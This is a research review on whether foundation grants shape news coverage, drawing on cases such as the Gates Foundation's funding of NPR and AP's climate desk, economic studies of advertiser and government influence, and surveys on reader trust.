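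Low rarely communicated with IRIN's managers, who had expected a pushy benefactor and written detailed rules against donor influence. They had also looked into setting up a celebrity advisory committee so that Low could associate with people such as Amal Clooney, though nothing came of it. The first large payment arrived so late that IRIN couldn't pay its journalists for several weeks. IRIN parted with the foundation by the end of 2015, having received $2 million.

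The firewall seems to have worked, but according to Wright and colleagues, Low's support for IRIN still earned him positive coverage in the Financial Times and The Guardian. A grant can therefore improve a donor's press in newspapers that had no part in the grant, and a researcher who counted only IRIN's articles would miss this effect.

### When newsrooms stand up to their funders

None of these outlets used a grant to investigate the foundation that gave it. WNET came close when it showed *Park Avenue*, although the station had neither made nor commissioned the film. The Guardian came closer, because its own journalists criticised the Gates Foundation while the foundation's money supported their development pages.

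Two smaller examples come from NPR. Its programme *On the Media* broadcast an edition about the network's practice of accepting grants for particular subjects. And when a funder told NPR's president, Kevin Klose, that it was dissatisfied with how a grant had been used, Klose ended the talks on renewing it. Edmonds reports both episodes but heard about the second from Klose, who had reason to remember it in his own favour. NPR and The Guardian also have enough other income to risk offending a funder.

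### Why scandals are a biased sample

Very few of the more than 32,000 American grants that Nisbet and colleagues counted caused a public argument, and those that did are not typical of the rest.

A scandal emerges only if someone notices the grant and someone is willing to talk. Sirota could report on "Pension Peril" because the Arnold Foundation had published its grants for 2013. Mayer could reconstruct the *Citizen Koch* negotiations because Lessin and Deal had kept notes of their telephone calls. ITVS might instead have turned down their first proposal with a polite letter citing a crowded schedule, or the filmmakers might have chosen another subject because they guessed that a film about a trustee would be hard to sell. In either case, the donor would have affected what viewers saw without leaving anything for Mayer to find.

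Influence is especially hard to detect when a funder chooses a newsroom that shares its goals, because it then has no need to send emails that could later prove embarrassing. A Pew Charitable Trusts officer told Edmonds that to make good grants, you "do your work thoroughly at the front end".

Grants that didn't change coverage also go unreported, since nobody writes an exposé about a foundation that paid for health reporting the editor would have run anyway. A list of scandals leaves out both these grants and the influence that went undetected, so it can't show how common influence is, or even whether the list overstates or understates the problem. Browne made a similar point about his own three cases. There was no comprehensive content analysis of foundation-funded journalism at the time, and he thought it would be "unfair to jump to critical conclusions via anecdote" (quoted on ISRF's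 *Professor Kate Wright*).

The funder's politics probably matter too. For several years around 2000, the Schumann Foundation, which campaigned for tighter rules on political donations, paid for NPR's reporting unit on money in politics. NPR's policy ruled out grants so narrow that they coincided with a donor's advocacy. The arrangement looks a lot like "Pension Peril", yet the foundation renewed the grant several times and Edmonds mentions no public outcry. Edmonds, who describes his politics as leftish, thought journalists often treated causes such as campaign finance reform as above criticism. Koch and Arnold wanted things that many journalists oppose, so their gifts were more likely to be investigated.

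## Counting stories: what has been measured in published coverage

Few researchers have studied foundations' influence by counting and coding the stories that newsrooms publish, though they could learn a good deal by doing so. Lincoln found a "dearth of literature" on how philanthropic money affects news content, and suggested comparing how foundation-funded and commercial newsrooms cover the same subject, such as public health, and following newsrooms over several years to see whether the money changes their coverage.

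Some newer research still counts grants rather than stories. *Philanthropy-supported journalism in Europe* (2025) uses Media Impact Funders' data on donations to British and Spanish media between 2009 and 2024. It shows that American foundations dominate this funding and identifies the subjects donors favour, but it does not show what the outlets published. In their study of IRIN, Wright and colleagues did analyse published stories, but only from that one outlet.

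### Comparisons by ownership

Researchers have studied who owns news outlets more than who gives them grants. *Does Media Ownership Matter for Journalistic Content?* (2025) reviews 56 studies, the vast majority of which found that ownership affects content. Most of this research concerns private owners, and few of the studies cover public broadcasters or "civil society" media, which include party newspapers, religious newspapers, foundation-owned papers such as The Guardian and donor-supported nonprofits such as ProPublica.

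Benson, Hessérus and colleagues (2025) cover these neglected groups in *How Media Ownership Matters*. They compare more than 50 outlets in the United States, Sweden and France under four kinds of owner: stock-market and other profit-maximising investors, private owners, civil society and the public. According to CJR, they spent ten years on the work and combined interviews with a review of the outlets' content and industry data. They conclude that the form of ownership affects how far coverage serves the public, takes a political side or promotes the owner's business interests, and that the effect depends on how an outlet is funded and which audience it seeks.

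This is good evidence that an outlet's structure affects its news, but it is little evidence about the effect of grants. The Guardian and The New York Times have very different owners, but both take foundation money. If nonprofits publish more investigations than commercial papers do, the cause could be their grants, their freedom from shareholders or the kind of journalist who starts a nonprofit. An average for all nonprofits also can't show whether a newsroom with a health grant covers health differently from one without.

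### How much coverage global health gets

Global health gets so little coverage that one grant could make a large difference at a single outlet. *Analyzing salience, themes, and actors in global health* (Bermejo and Ndulue, 2024) used the Media Cloud news database to measure coverage in eight countries from November 2023 to January 2024. Global health accounted for 0.6% to 0.7% of all news in nearly every country, including the United States, Britain and India, and for 1.1% in Nigeria. It typically got more coverage than gender equality but less than climate change, the economy or the war in Ukraine.

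At that rate, an outlet that publishes 1,000 stories a month would run six or seven on global health. If a grant paid for two reporters who each wrote one such story a week, the outlet's coverage of the subject would more than double, but the national share would barely change.

Bermejo and Ndulue did not compare funded outlets with unfunded ones. Their figures also do not show how much coverage there would be without grants, since the Gates Foundation was already paying several newsrooms to report on the subject. The foundation also paid for the study, and the researchers shared the results with global health organisations to help them "craft effective messages and programs". The research would therefore help those organisations influence coverage the foundation was not paying for.

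### The Associated Press's climate desk

In February 2022 the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stories appear in thousands of outlets, announced its largest expansion paid for by philanthropy. According to AP's own report, published in The Independent as *Climate grant illustrates growth in philanthropy-funded news* (2022), more than $8 million over three years would come from the Hewlett, Rockefeller and Walton Family foundations, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, and Quadrivium, the foundation of James and Kathryn Murdoch. AP would assign more than two dozen journalists to climate, about 20 of them new hires, in Africa, Brazil, India and the United States. The grants come to about $133,000 a year for each new hire, so they probably covered most of the cost.

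Brian Carovillano, the AP vice president in charge of grants, said that AP accepts money to cover certain areas but that funders have no influence on the stories. He also said he had to get used to the idea that funders had goals of their own, and called the grant "a mutually beneficial arrangement". Hewlett's share was $750,000. The foundation's grant record, *The Associated Press* (2022), describes a "hands-off" approach with no editorial control, and lists the purpose of the new coverage as helping people understand the effects of climate change and countering misinformation about it.

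The Rockefeller Foundation's *Supporting Media to Fight the Climate Crisis* reports that AP went from two full-time climate journalists to 21 in about a year. Carovillano said AP's ambitions on climate had exceeded its means for years, so it almost certainly would not have hired so many so quickly without the grant. AP said in its review of the year, published as iNFOnews' *2022 Notebook*, that it had "stepped up its coverage" of climate change around the world. Its climate editor, Peter Prengaman, credited a separate grant with increasing its reporting on water in the United States, according to the Walton Family Foundation (2023).

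AP therefore very likely published more climate stories because of the money. But these sources count staff rather than articles, so they can't show how large the increase was. Some of the new staff may also have taken over work that AP's general reporters used to do.

There is much less evidence on framing. Sarah Nordgren, a former AP deputy managing editor working as a climate consultant, told the Rockefeller Foundation "100 percent" when asked whether a news desk could help fight climate change. She also said that AP was "adamantly not an advocacy news organization". The foundation expected the reporters to cover technologies that make an energy transition possible, a subject it supports, but one of the desk's first hires was a reporter who checks companies' claims to be green. Someone would have to read and code the desk's stories to find out which kind was more common.

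### After the first grant ended

The original three-year grant ran out in early 2025, but AP had received other climate grants by then. In October 2022 the Hewlett Foundation gave AP another $567,330 over 27 months for climate reporting in Africa and Southeast Asia. Hewlett also lists a grant for AP's "continued deep coverage" of climate change in poorer regions. In April 2023 the Walton Family Foundation gave AP $2.5 million over three years to keep three environment and water journalists and add two more. The conservative Washington Free Beacon reported that AP also received $300,000 in 2022 from the KR Foundation, a Danish organisation that wants a rapid end to fossil fuels.

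AP's climate desk appears to have survived, although its current size is unclear. Nieman Reports' *What Is Happening to Climate Journalism?* (2026) lists AP among the organisations that expanded their climate teams in 2022 and warns that many are now pulling back, but the cuts it describes are at other organisations. CBS News has no climate reporters left. The Washington Post laid off 14 climate journalists in February 2026, or 74% of its climate desk, and NPR cut two climate positions and moved the other eight people to its national desk. AP was still publishing climate stories this year, including one on natural fertilisers that appears in Covering Climate Now's *Why Did NPR Fire Its Climate Editor?*.

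Grants may have helped protect AP's desk while commercial owners closed theirs. But the comparison isn't a clean test, because the Post laid off almost half its newsroom at the same time, and NPR has had grants for climate reporting too. AP's coverage since 2025 isn't a clean test either, because the money changed hands rather than stopping.

A better test would follow a newsroom whose grants stopped altogether. Scientific American's *Science journalism on the ropes worldwide as U.S. aid cuts bite* describes grants for science reporting drying up. It quotes the media researcher Marius Dragomir as saying that "a lot of that coverage is disappearing", which is an informed impression rather than a count.

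### The Media Research Center's count

The business branch of the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, counted AP's climate stories in the year after the grant. It found at least 64 "warning of environmental calamity", containing more than 500 "environmental extremism buzzwords", according to the Washington Examiner's *Explosion of AP climate change stories following $8 million environmental grant* (2023). The center concluded that AP was acting as a "de facto mouthpiece" for its donors.

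The headline's "explosion" can't be judged without a figure for the year before the grant, which the Examiner doesn't give. If AP had published 60 such stories that year, 64 would be almost no change. Sixty-four is also a strangely small number for a team of 21, about three stories each in a year. AP's climate journalists must have written far more, so the center evidently counted only certain stories, and the Examiner doesn't explain how they were selected.

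There is also no comparison with another news agency. AP's count could have risen because of floods, heatwaves or a new climate law that every agency was covering. *International Wire Services Coverage of Climate Change or Global Warming, 2004-2026* (Boykoff, Bruns and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for such a comparison, tracking climate coverage at AP, Agence France-Presse, the Canadian Press and United Press International from 18 years before the grant.

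The same research group, the Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado, has shown how much the choice of dates matters. It found that worldwide climate coverage in 2022 was 11% lower than in 2021 but 38% higher than in 2020 (*A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming*, 2022). A critic who compared 2022 with 2020 would probably find a rise at almost any outlet, with or without a grant. Monthly figures swing even more. MeCCO found that wire-service coverage rose 76% in November 2022, the month of a UN climate conference (*Chronicle of climate chaos*, 2022), then fell 36% in December (*Recent events are a continuation of a decades-long destabilization*, 2022).

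The coding of the language is the weakest part of the count. "Climate change" appeared 212 times, and "warming" or "global warming" 140 times. These are ordinary names for the subject, but they make up well over half of the language counted as extreme. Even a story that called climate change a hoax would have added to the total. "Disaster" and "climate disaster" appeared only 30 times in 64 stories, and one of those uses was in a headline about the cost of the damage.

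The center also openly opposed the grant. NewsBusters' *AP Climate Army?*, published on the center's site, gave readers AP's phone number and urged them to demand that the agency "reject climate alarmism". A hostile group can still count accurately, but a fair test would use coders who didn't know which agency had written each story and a list of words that distinguished alarm from description.

In one example the center highlighted, AP wrote that climate change would make the world "sicker, hungrier, poorer, gloomier and way more dangerous". The language is strong, but AP was describing a UN scientific report, apparently the one the UN's climate panel released on 28 February 2022. That was less than two weeks after AP announced the grant and before it could have hired much of the team, so AP may well have published the same story without the money.

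The center did raise a fair point about disclosure. AP puts a notice on grant-supported stories, and Poynter (2024) gives the wording for one funder: "This story was supported by funding from the Walton Family Foundation." A newspaper that republishes the story might leave the notice out. Researchers could also use the notices to separate the funded stories from the rest of AP's output.

### Comparing a funded outlet with an unfunded one

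One outlet's count can be misleading, because a rise that looks like a new priority may be happening at other outlets too. Media Matters, a progressive watchdog, found that PBS NewsHour, which has long taken foundation money, aired 60 climate segments in 2020 and 151 in 2021. Over the same period, the morning shows on ABC, CBS and NBC went from 158 segments to 363. If NewsHour's climate coverage had grown at the same rate, it would have aired about 138 segments in 2021, so only about 13 of its additional segments need a separate explanation.

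Economists often make this kind of comparison with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure the change at the outlet that got the money and the change over the same period at a similar outlet that didn't, then subtract the second from the first. In an invented example, a foundation gives one newspaper, the Courier, a climate grant and gives another, the Herald, nothing.

| Climate stories | Year before the grant | Year after | Change |
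|---|---|---|---|
| Courier (grant) | 120 | 200 | +80 |
| Herald (no grant) | 100 | 140 | +40 |
| Courier's change minus Herald's | | | **+40** |

A simple before-and-after count would put the grant's effect at 80 stories. Comparing the two papers in the second year would put it at 60, but the Courier was already ahead by 20. Difference-in-differences gives 40 because it removes both that lead and the rise the two papers shared.

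The result depends on assuming that the Courier's count would have risen by 40 stories without the grant, as the Herald's did. Nobody can check this directly. The estimate also depends on whether growth is compared in stories or percentages. The Herald's coverage grew by 40%, and if the Courier's had grown by the same percentage, it would have reached 168 stories and the estimated effect would be 32 instead of 40.

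Selection can still make the answer wrong. Suppose the Courier had just appointed an editor who planned to move two reporters to the climate beat, which would have produced 30 more stories with or without the grant, and the foundation chose the Courier because of that plan. The calculation would still give 40, but the grant would have caused only 10 of the 40 stories.

Researchers can look for this problem by comparing the two newspapers over several years before the grant. If the Courier was already pulling ahead of the Herald, the grant probably explains less of the gap. This check wouldn't reveal a plan the editor had only just made, and a foundation that spends months talking to an editor is likely to hear about such plans before any researcher does.

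It can also be hard to find an unfunded outlet to play the Herald's part in the comparison. The Walton Family Foundation has paid for climate or water coverage at both AP and NPR, so neither could serve as an unfunded comparison for the other. Other newspapers also print AP's stories. If the Herald did, a grant to AP would raise the Herald's count too, and the grant's effect would look smaller than it was.

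Finally, a researcher should count stories on other subjects. If the Courier published 40 more climate stories and 40 fewer about local courts, the grant moved reporters from courts to climate instead of adding any.

### Criticism of the funder

The same method could test whether a newsroom criticises its funder less after a grant, but the numbers would usually be much smaller. Suppose the Courier and the Herald each publish 50 stories a year about programmes that the foundation supports. The share that quote an independent critic falls from 30% to 20% at the Courier and from 30% to 28% at the Herald. The difference between the two declines is eight percentage points, or four stories. One reporter's long illness could explain that, so a researcher would need many outlets or many years to be confident of an effect.

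No study on that scale exists for the Gates Foundation, the funder that most obviously warrants one. The most detailed examination is *Journalism's Gates keepers* (2020), by the journalist Tim Schwab in CJR. Schwab looked through nearly 20,000 of the foundation's grants and counted more than $250 million for journalism. That total includes money for a film company, an advertising agency, training organisations and charities attached to news outlets, as well as newsrooms. It excludes contracts, and the foundation declined to supply its own figure.

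Schwab then read some of the coverage, focusing on NPR. The network had received $17.5 million from the foundation in ten grants since 2000, all of it for reporting on global health and education. By the end of 2019, NPR had mentioned the foundation more than 560 times, including 95 times on Goats and Soda, the global health blog the foundation helps fund.

Much of this coverage, in Schwab's view, was favourable and told from the perspective of the foundation or its grantees. In August 2019, NPR reported on an experiment to help poor families move to wealthier neighbourhoods. The foundation was helping to fund the experiment and had a connection to every expert in the story. A month later, an NPR story about the world's slow progress against poverty cited two sources, the foundation and a research group it funds. In a 2018 interview, NPR asked Bill Gates "tough questions" that came mostly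 from a list he had written and already answered.

NPR told Schwab that funding is "separate from the editorial decision-making process". Pam Fessler, who reported the housing story, said the foundation's money "was not a factor in why or how we did the story" and that she had spoken to people she didn't quote. NPR disclosed the funding at the end of that story, as it does in the vast majority of its articles about Gates. NPR also covered criticism of the foundation for giving an award to Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, despite his record on human rights. The foundation strongly disputed that its grantees had compromised their independence.

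Schwab's examples are persuasive evidence that NPR sometimes relied too heavily on people with ties to its funder, but they don't show that the funding was the reason. Schwab chose the stories to illustrate an argument, and didn't code all 560 mentions or a random sample of them. He also didn't compare them with similar stories from an outlet without Gates money. That comparison matters because the foundation funds so much of global health and education that a reporter anywhere would struggle to avoid its grantees. David Bornstein, a founder of the Solutions Journalism Network, told Schwab that the foundation's grants "basically blanket the whole world".

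Schwab acknowledges that outlets with no obvious financial ties to the foundation also tend to cover it favourably. He suggests that its giving may have influenced how the media in general portray it, and that journalists are always looking for heroes. The foundation may also have earned some of the praise, for example by helping to reduce polio.

Schwab found a similar pattern at Africa Check, a fact-checking organisation that received Gates money through the Poynter Institute and later directly. Of 16 checks related to Bill and Melinda Gates or their foundation, he thought the overwhelming majority supported or defended them. The only one that even mildly challenged the foundation corrected an employee's tweet about how often a child dies of malaria. But false rumours about Gates are common in Africa, and an honest fact-checker would reject them whoever funded it. Showing bias would require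 finding a false verdict or a damaging claim that Africa Check had ignored. Africa Check said its funders have no influence over which claims it checks or what it concludes.

The clearest evidence on framing comes from a Gates Foundation grantee, the Solutions Journalism Network, which trains journalists and funds reporting on attempts to solve problems. The foundation has given it $6.3 million. When the journalist Tim Schwab asked for examples of the network's work that criticised the foundation, its co-founder David Bornstein objected to the question. He said that most of the network's stories were about efforts to solve problems and so tended to be "not as critical as traditional journalism". By paying for such stories, the foundation can get less critical coverage without asking anyone to drop a criticism. The effect on the news as a whole is harder to judge, because some of the reporters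 might have written similar stories anyway.

Bornstein and his co-founder, Tina Rosenberg, also wrote a New York Times column on solutions. Schwab found 15 columns that mentioned the Gateses, their foundation or organisations it funds. The columns disclosed the writers' ties to the network but not the network's ties to Gates. Rosenberg agreed that columns about Gates-funded projects should have disclosed the Gates ties too. The writers asked the Times to add a notice to several columns but said that six didn't need one.

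Some reporting on the foundation has been critical. The Los Angeles Times investigated its investments in 2007, and the freelance journalists Robert Fortner and Alex Park later examined its polio campaign for De Correspondent and its influence on global health for HuffPost. During both freelance investigations, the foundation contacted the journalists' editors directly, which it called normal media relations. The editors stood by the reporters.

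Fortner now mostly avoids pitching stories to outlets that take Gates Foundation money, because he thinks the conflict of interest "makes a good-faith pitching process impossible". If other critics do the same, funded outlets will publish less criticism of the foundation even if their editors never reject a critical story.

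## Natural experiments with advertisers, governments and corporate donors

Economists have studied advertisers, governments and corporate donors more closely than they have studied foundations. They often know how much an advertiser or a government spent at each outlet and when, and they can compare outlets that had the same news to cover. Research on foundations mostly lacks such comparisons, so the studies of other payers are the best guide to how much a payer's money can change content.

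Few of these studies are natural experiments in the strict sense, where chance or an outside event decides who gets the money. Advertisers, governments and corporate donors choose whom to pay, just as foundations do. The economists try to rule out selection by adjusting for other explanations and by comparing the same outlet, or the same donor and recipient, over time.

### Money and favourable mentions

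Personal finance magazines recommend mutual funds, which pool savers' money and invest it, and also carry ads from the companies that run those funds. *Do Ads Influence Editors* (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2005) compared the funds that five publications mentioned between 1997 and 2002 with each company's advertising there over the previous 12 months. Funds suit this test because their quality is fairly easy to measure. The study could adjust for a fund's past returns, fees, size and independent rating, and for how much its company advertised elsewhere.

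Reuter and Zitzewitz found that a fund from a heavy advertiser was more than twice as likely to appear on Money magazine's annual list of 100 recommended funds as one from a company that didn't advertise there (3.0% versus 1.3%). After adjustments, $1 million of advertising in Money still raised a typical fund's chance of making the list from about 0.5% to 0.7%. At Kiplinger's Personal Finance and SmartMoney, the same amount roughly doubled the chance of a favourable mention. They also estimated which funds each magazine would have chosen if advertising had no influence.

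| Publication | Share of advertising revenue from mutual funds | Favourable mentions that would have gone to other funds |
|---|---|---|
| Kiplinger's | 28% | 23% |
| SmartMoney | 16% | 22% |
| Money | 15% | 8–9% |
| Wall Street Journal | 3.8% | No effect found |
| New York Times | 1.1% | No effect found |

The Journal's result is weaker evidence than the Times's, because the Journal column in the study mostly reported industry news and seldom recommended funds.

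Reuter and Zitzewitz found that advertisers got more praise, but couldn't establish that they got less criticism in Kiplinger's or SmartMoney, which also published negative articles about funds.

In 1996 Kiplinger's printed statements from editors at several personal finance publications, including these three magazines, that advertisers had no influence on what they published, and the editors may have believed it. A former reporter at one of the magazines told the researchers that reporters commonly searched a database for suitable funds, then chose among them partly by which companies had senior people available to quote. Large advertisers made a point of meeting reporters when visiting the offices on business. An advertiser could gain from this without anyone asking for a favour, much as a foundation might gain from the months of "courting" that Scott describes.

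A favourable mention in one of the magazines was followed by a 7–8% increase in the fund's size over the next year, so mentions were valuable to the funds. Readers lost little, because the magazines had plenty of acceptable funds to choose from and the advertisers' funds performed about as well as the ones they displaced. Similarly, an editor with a long list of worthwhile health stories can pick the ones a funder would like without publishing anything inaccurate or dull.

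Reuter and Zitzewitz found that fund companies that began advertising in Money during the six months before its annual list were more likely to appear on it. They concluded that the advertising itself was the most likely explanation, though they couldn't rule out that companies might advertise in a magazine because its readers already like their funds.

### Money and silence

Governments and car makers often want less coverage. Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011), in *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals*, studied Argentina's four main newspapers from April 1998 to December 2007. A research assistant measured how much of each front page dealt with corruption in the national government then in office, and found 101 scandals. The researchers compared this coverage with the government's monthly advertising spending in each paper. Most of the spending figures came from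 Poder Ciudadano, a transparency group on whose board Di Tella sat for part of the period.

In a month when the government spent 260,000 pesos more on advertising in a newspaper, a fairly typical variation, the paper devoted 0.23 of a front page less to corruption. This is a large difference because the average was only about half a front page a month. Government advertising had no clear relationship with coverage of scandals in the police, the church or the trade unions, so the papers weren't simply avoiding all scandals.

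Selection explained much of the original pattern. Presidents spent more at newspapers that shared their politics, and those papers covered their scandals less. When Di Tella and Franceschelli compared each paper only with itself under the same president, the estimated effect fell by more than half, to 0.23 of a page. Selection could explain a quite different share of the pattern for foundations, but a study that only compared funded newsrooms with unfunded ones might overstate the effect of grants just as badly.

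The newspapers that received more advertising gave scandals less space but were not clearly slower to report them. A researcher who checked only whether each paper had covered a scandal would therefore have found little difference between them. At the two largest papers, more corruption coverage coincided with higher sales, which may be why they didn't ignore scandals altogether.

Di Tella and Franceschelli don't claim to have proved that advertising caused the lighter coverage. The government may instead have avoided placing advertisements beside corruption stories, or punished papers after they ran them. In December 2002 the province of Neuquén withdrew nearly all its advertising from the newspaper Río Negro, which was reporting a bribery scandal involving the governor. Argentina's Supreme Court later ruled that this violated the paper's right to free speech. In that case the coverage led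 to the loss of advertising, though other editors could infer that a similar story might lose them advertising too. In the national data, changes in advertising tended to come before changes in coverage.

Research on car recalls avoids some of these problems. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante, Knight and Sen, 2021) examined how US newspapers covered safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. Since the advertising came before the recall, the recall coverage can't have caused it. Readers' tastes are also unlikely to explain the result, because people want to know if their car is dangerous, whereas a magazine's readers may well have wanted to read about its advertisers' funds.

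The effect was larger for severe recalls, which most damage a manufacturer's reputation and which drivers most need to hear about. It was smaller where newspapers competed for readers and larger where they competed with online platforms for advertising. Beattie and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that less coverage of recalls was associated with more fatal accidents.

### Corporate foundations and the nonprofits they fund

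The closest research on foundations themselves concerns grants from large companies' foundations to nonprofits that comment on government policy. Before making a rule final, American federal agencies must publish a proposed version and consider public comments. An agency may discount a company's comment as self-interested but take it more seriously if a nonprofit with different interests agrees.

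In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) matched regulatory comments submitted between 2003 and 2016 with the tax records of corporate foundations. Their sample included 892 companies and 11,002 nonprofits that had received at least one corporate grant. A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a donor if it had received a gift from that donor the year before. The researchers compared each donor-nonprofit pair with itself in other years, so a long-standing shared interest can't explain the increase.

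The nonprofit's comments also resembled the donor's most closely in the year after a gift. When a company's recent grantees had commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer in wording to the company's comment.

The nonprofits may have changed their positions for money. Bertrand and colleagues mention a "no-strings attached" gift of $1 million from the Coca-Cola Foundation to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began describing the evidence as "unclear".

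Alternatively, a company might give to nonprofits that already agree with it about a forthcoming rule, so that they can afford to comment. Bertrand and colleagues can't exclude this, although companies would have to time and target their gifts very precisely. Even in that case, an agency that didn't know about the gifts could be misled, because it would hear more from the company's allies than from equally sincere nonprofits without a donor. Readers could be misled in the same way if foundations paid for more reporting of one side of a debate.

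The 76% figure doesn't measure how a grant affects a newspaper. Newsrooms that take grants usually have a firewall between funders and editors, while many of these nonprofits exist partly to argue for a position. Most corporate giving also seems to have motives other than politics. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* that 6.3% of it may be politically motivated.

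### When a payer's money changes content

The magazines that favoured advertisers got between 15% and 28% of their advertising revenue from fund companies, while the newspapers that didn't got less than 4% from them. Foundations supply nearly half the revenue of INN's members, so many nonprofit newsrooms are highly exposed by that standard. But the closest parallel to Kiplinger's is a newsroom that gets a quarter of its money from a single foundation, or from several that want the same thing.

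A payer can have more influence over a newsroom than its share of revenue suggests. In Argentina, government advertising made up less than 5% of the total at Clarín and 29% at Página 12 in April 2004. Yet Di Tella and Franceschelli found a statistically clear effect at Clarín and not at Página 12, where the estimate was larger but much less precise. Clarín's owner also needed the government's goodwill for its cable-television licences. A foundation's influence can likewise exceed the value of its grant. If funders follow one another to the same newsrooms, as some of Nisbet and colleagues' interviewees believed, a newsroom that loses one may find the others harder to persuade.

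The payer's stake in the particular story seems to matter too. Car makers had most to lose from severe recalls, and newspapers played those down the most. A foundation that funds malaria reporting has little to lose from an article about a corrupt hospital supplier, but much more to lose from an investigation of its own malaria programme or of a law it is trying to get passed. Studies that look for foundations' influence across all health coverage might miss an effect confined to the few stories in which they have a lot at stake.

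Competition for readers reduced the bias in recall coverage, and a strong reputation may do the same. Reuter and Zitzewitz suggest that the national newspapers had more reputation at stake than the magazines. But the newspapers also depended less on the fund companies, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Either could also explain why The Guardian and NPR have published criticism of their funders. A small site that gives away specialist articles has less to fear from disappointed readers, though it still has to look credible to the officials its funders hope to reach.

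The fund companies wanted attention, which editors could give them by choosing one acceptable fund over another. Suppressing bad news is riskier, because a rival may publish it and readers may notice the omission. Foundations mostly want attention for their causes, which an editor can provide easily and with a clear conscience, so the most likely effect of a grant is more coverage.

### Whether these results exaggerate the risk from foundations

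Unlike the payers in these studies, foundations have a good reason not to interfere with stories. A fund company profits when savers act on a recommendation, and a car maker benefits if drivers never hear about a recall. A foundation usually sells no product, and coverage that readers distrust does little for its cause. On this view, the studies measure what happens when payers have a direct interest in misleading people, which few foundations have.

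But advertisers changed content even though they had officially bought only advertising space. A topic grant openly pays for coverage of the foundation's subject. It also pays reporters' wages, whereas a magazine that lost one fund company's advertisements could still pay its staff. If advertising changed more than a fifth of favourable mentions at two magazines, a topic grant could plausibly have a larger effect on which subjects a newsroom covers.

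The economists' methods can also miss effects that outlets share. Di Tella and Franceschelli acknowledge that their test would have found nothing if all four Argentine newspapers had been equally biased. This is a serious limitation for global health, where Gates Foundation money is so widespread that it may affect unfunded outlets too.

The argument that the studies exaggerate the risk is therefore more convincing for what individual stories conclude than for which subjects journalists cover. It is weakest for stories about the foundation itself, because there the funder's interest in avoiding coverage is most like a car maker's.

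Competition between payers may not correct the problem either. Reuter and Zitzewitz point out that outlets with opposing politics can offset one another's bias, but nobody has much reason to pay for bias against advertisers. Foundations sometimes fund opposing sides of a political dispute. But on a subject such as malaria, where they largely agree about the goal, a reporter who doubts their preferred remedy may find no one to pay for the investigation.

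## Readers: what they know about the money and whether it changes trust

Newsrooms disclose their funders so that readers can allow for any influence on the coverage, but most Americans apparently don't know about the money.

### How many people know that foundations pay for news

For their 2024 white paper, Ha and colleagues surveyed 1,008 American adults through Qualtrics, an online survey company. They set quotas to match the 2020 census by age, gender, ethnicity, education and region, and excluded people who failed an attention check or answered too quickly. 17% (172 people) said they knew of any philanthropies or foundations that fund local news.

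Some of those 172 may have been guessing. When the survey asked them for names, several gave the Knight, MacArthur or Gates foundations, but others gave the Make-A-Wish Foundation, the television network Telemundo and El Paso Matters, which is itself a nonprofit newsroom. But the question covered only local news, so someone who had heard a foundation thanked on national radio might have answered no. The respondents were also volunteers on an online panel, and quotas can't guarantee that they know as much about the news business as other people do. Even so, awareness would have to be several times higher than 17% before a newsroom could assume that its readers knew about the funding.

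Ha and colleagues cite a 2020 Knight Foundation survey in which 85% of Americans thought it important for news organisations to be free from the influence of their financial supporters.

Readers may notice extra coverage without knowing who paid for it. In the white paper's survey, 41% said local news had increased its coverage of climate change and the environment, the highest share for any subject. Racial issues came second. Foundations often fund both, and Ha and colleagues concluded that funders' heavy investment in climate reporting had "paid off". But 35% saw more coverage of public safety, which they don't count among the commonly funded subjects. The survey didn't establish whether respondents' local outlets had climate grants or what they had published. People might well remember more climate stories after a summer of floods and fires, whoever had paid for the reporting.

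### Whether people prefer foundation money to advertising

The white paper claims that people trust philanthropy-funded journalism "four times more" than journalism funded by business. Lincoln repeats this as a finding that Americans consider foundation-funded news considerably more trustworthy than news funded by advertising.

In their survey, Ha and colleagues asked people how far they agreed that they trust stories more when they know the stories are "funded by non-profit news organizations rather than business". The question doesn't quite support either version, because it includes neither foundations nor advertising, and a respondent could reasonably have taken it to be about who owns the newsroom.

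The "four times" seems to compare how many people agreed with how many disagreed. It doesn't mean anyone's trust was four times as strong. The text gives no percentages, so the ratio could describe 60% against 15%, or 20% against 5% with most people undecided. Survey respondents also tend to agree with statements they are offered, which would push the ratio up.

Other answers in the survey suggest mild approval. A third of respondents had a positive impression of foundations that fund local news, 13% had a negative one, and more than half had neither. Most thought the funding made no difference to local journalism, and among the rest, about twice as many expected it to improve quality as to harm it. Five in six hadn't known that such funding existed, so many of these answers must be first reactions.

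The approval may have more to do with how readers see business than with how they see foundations. Trusting News, a group that trains newsrooms to explain their work, reports that Jacob Nelson, who co-wrote *The New Advertisers*, has found that people distrust news largely because they believe journalists put profit before truth. Someone who believes that could prefer almost any funder that isn't trying to make money, without having considered what a health foundation might want.

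Ha and colleagues advise funders to "embrace transparency and disclosure without worrying about negative consequences". Their evidence is too thin to support that advice, because a person can approve of nonprofit funding in general and still distrust a story about pensions on learning that John Arnold paid for it. Their white paper also comes from Journalism Funding Partners, whose business is passing foundation money to newspapers.

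### Experiments with labels

To test directly whether a funding notice changes trust, researchers can show the same story to two randomly chosen groups, include the notice for only one, and ask both how much they trust the story. Published experiments that name a particular foundation are hard to find, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of other kinds of label.

Janet Coats and Brittany Shaughnessy of the University of Florida described the closest one for Poynter (2024). They showed a demographically representative group of American adults an article labelled as coming from either a nonprofit or a for-profit news organisation. The nonprofit label changed neither how credible people found the reporting nor whether they wanted to return to the source, regardless of whether they trusted journalists in general. The Poynter article doesn't give the number of participants or the size of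 any effect, so the label may still have a small effect. The result also seems to conflict with the white paper's survey, in which people said they would trust nonprofit-funded stories more. People may be poor at predicting how a label will affect them, or the participants may not have noticed it.

In *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility*, Peacock, Masullo and Stroud (2022) ran two online experiments with labels that identified the type of news story. The labels attracted little attention and didn't change how credible readers found the stories. Readers remembered a label better when it explained the type of story.

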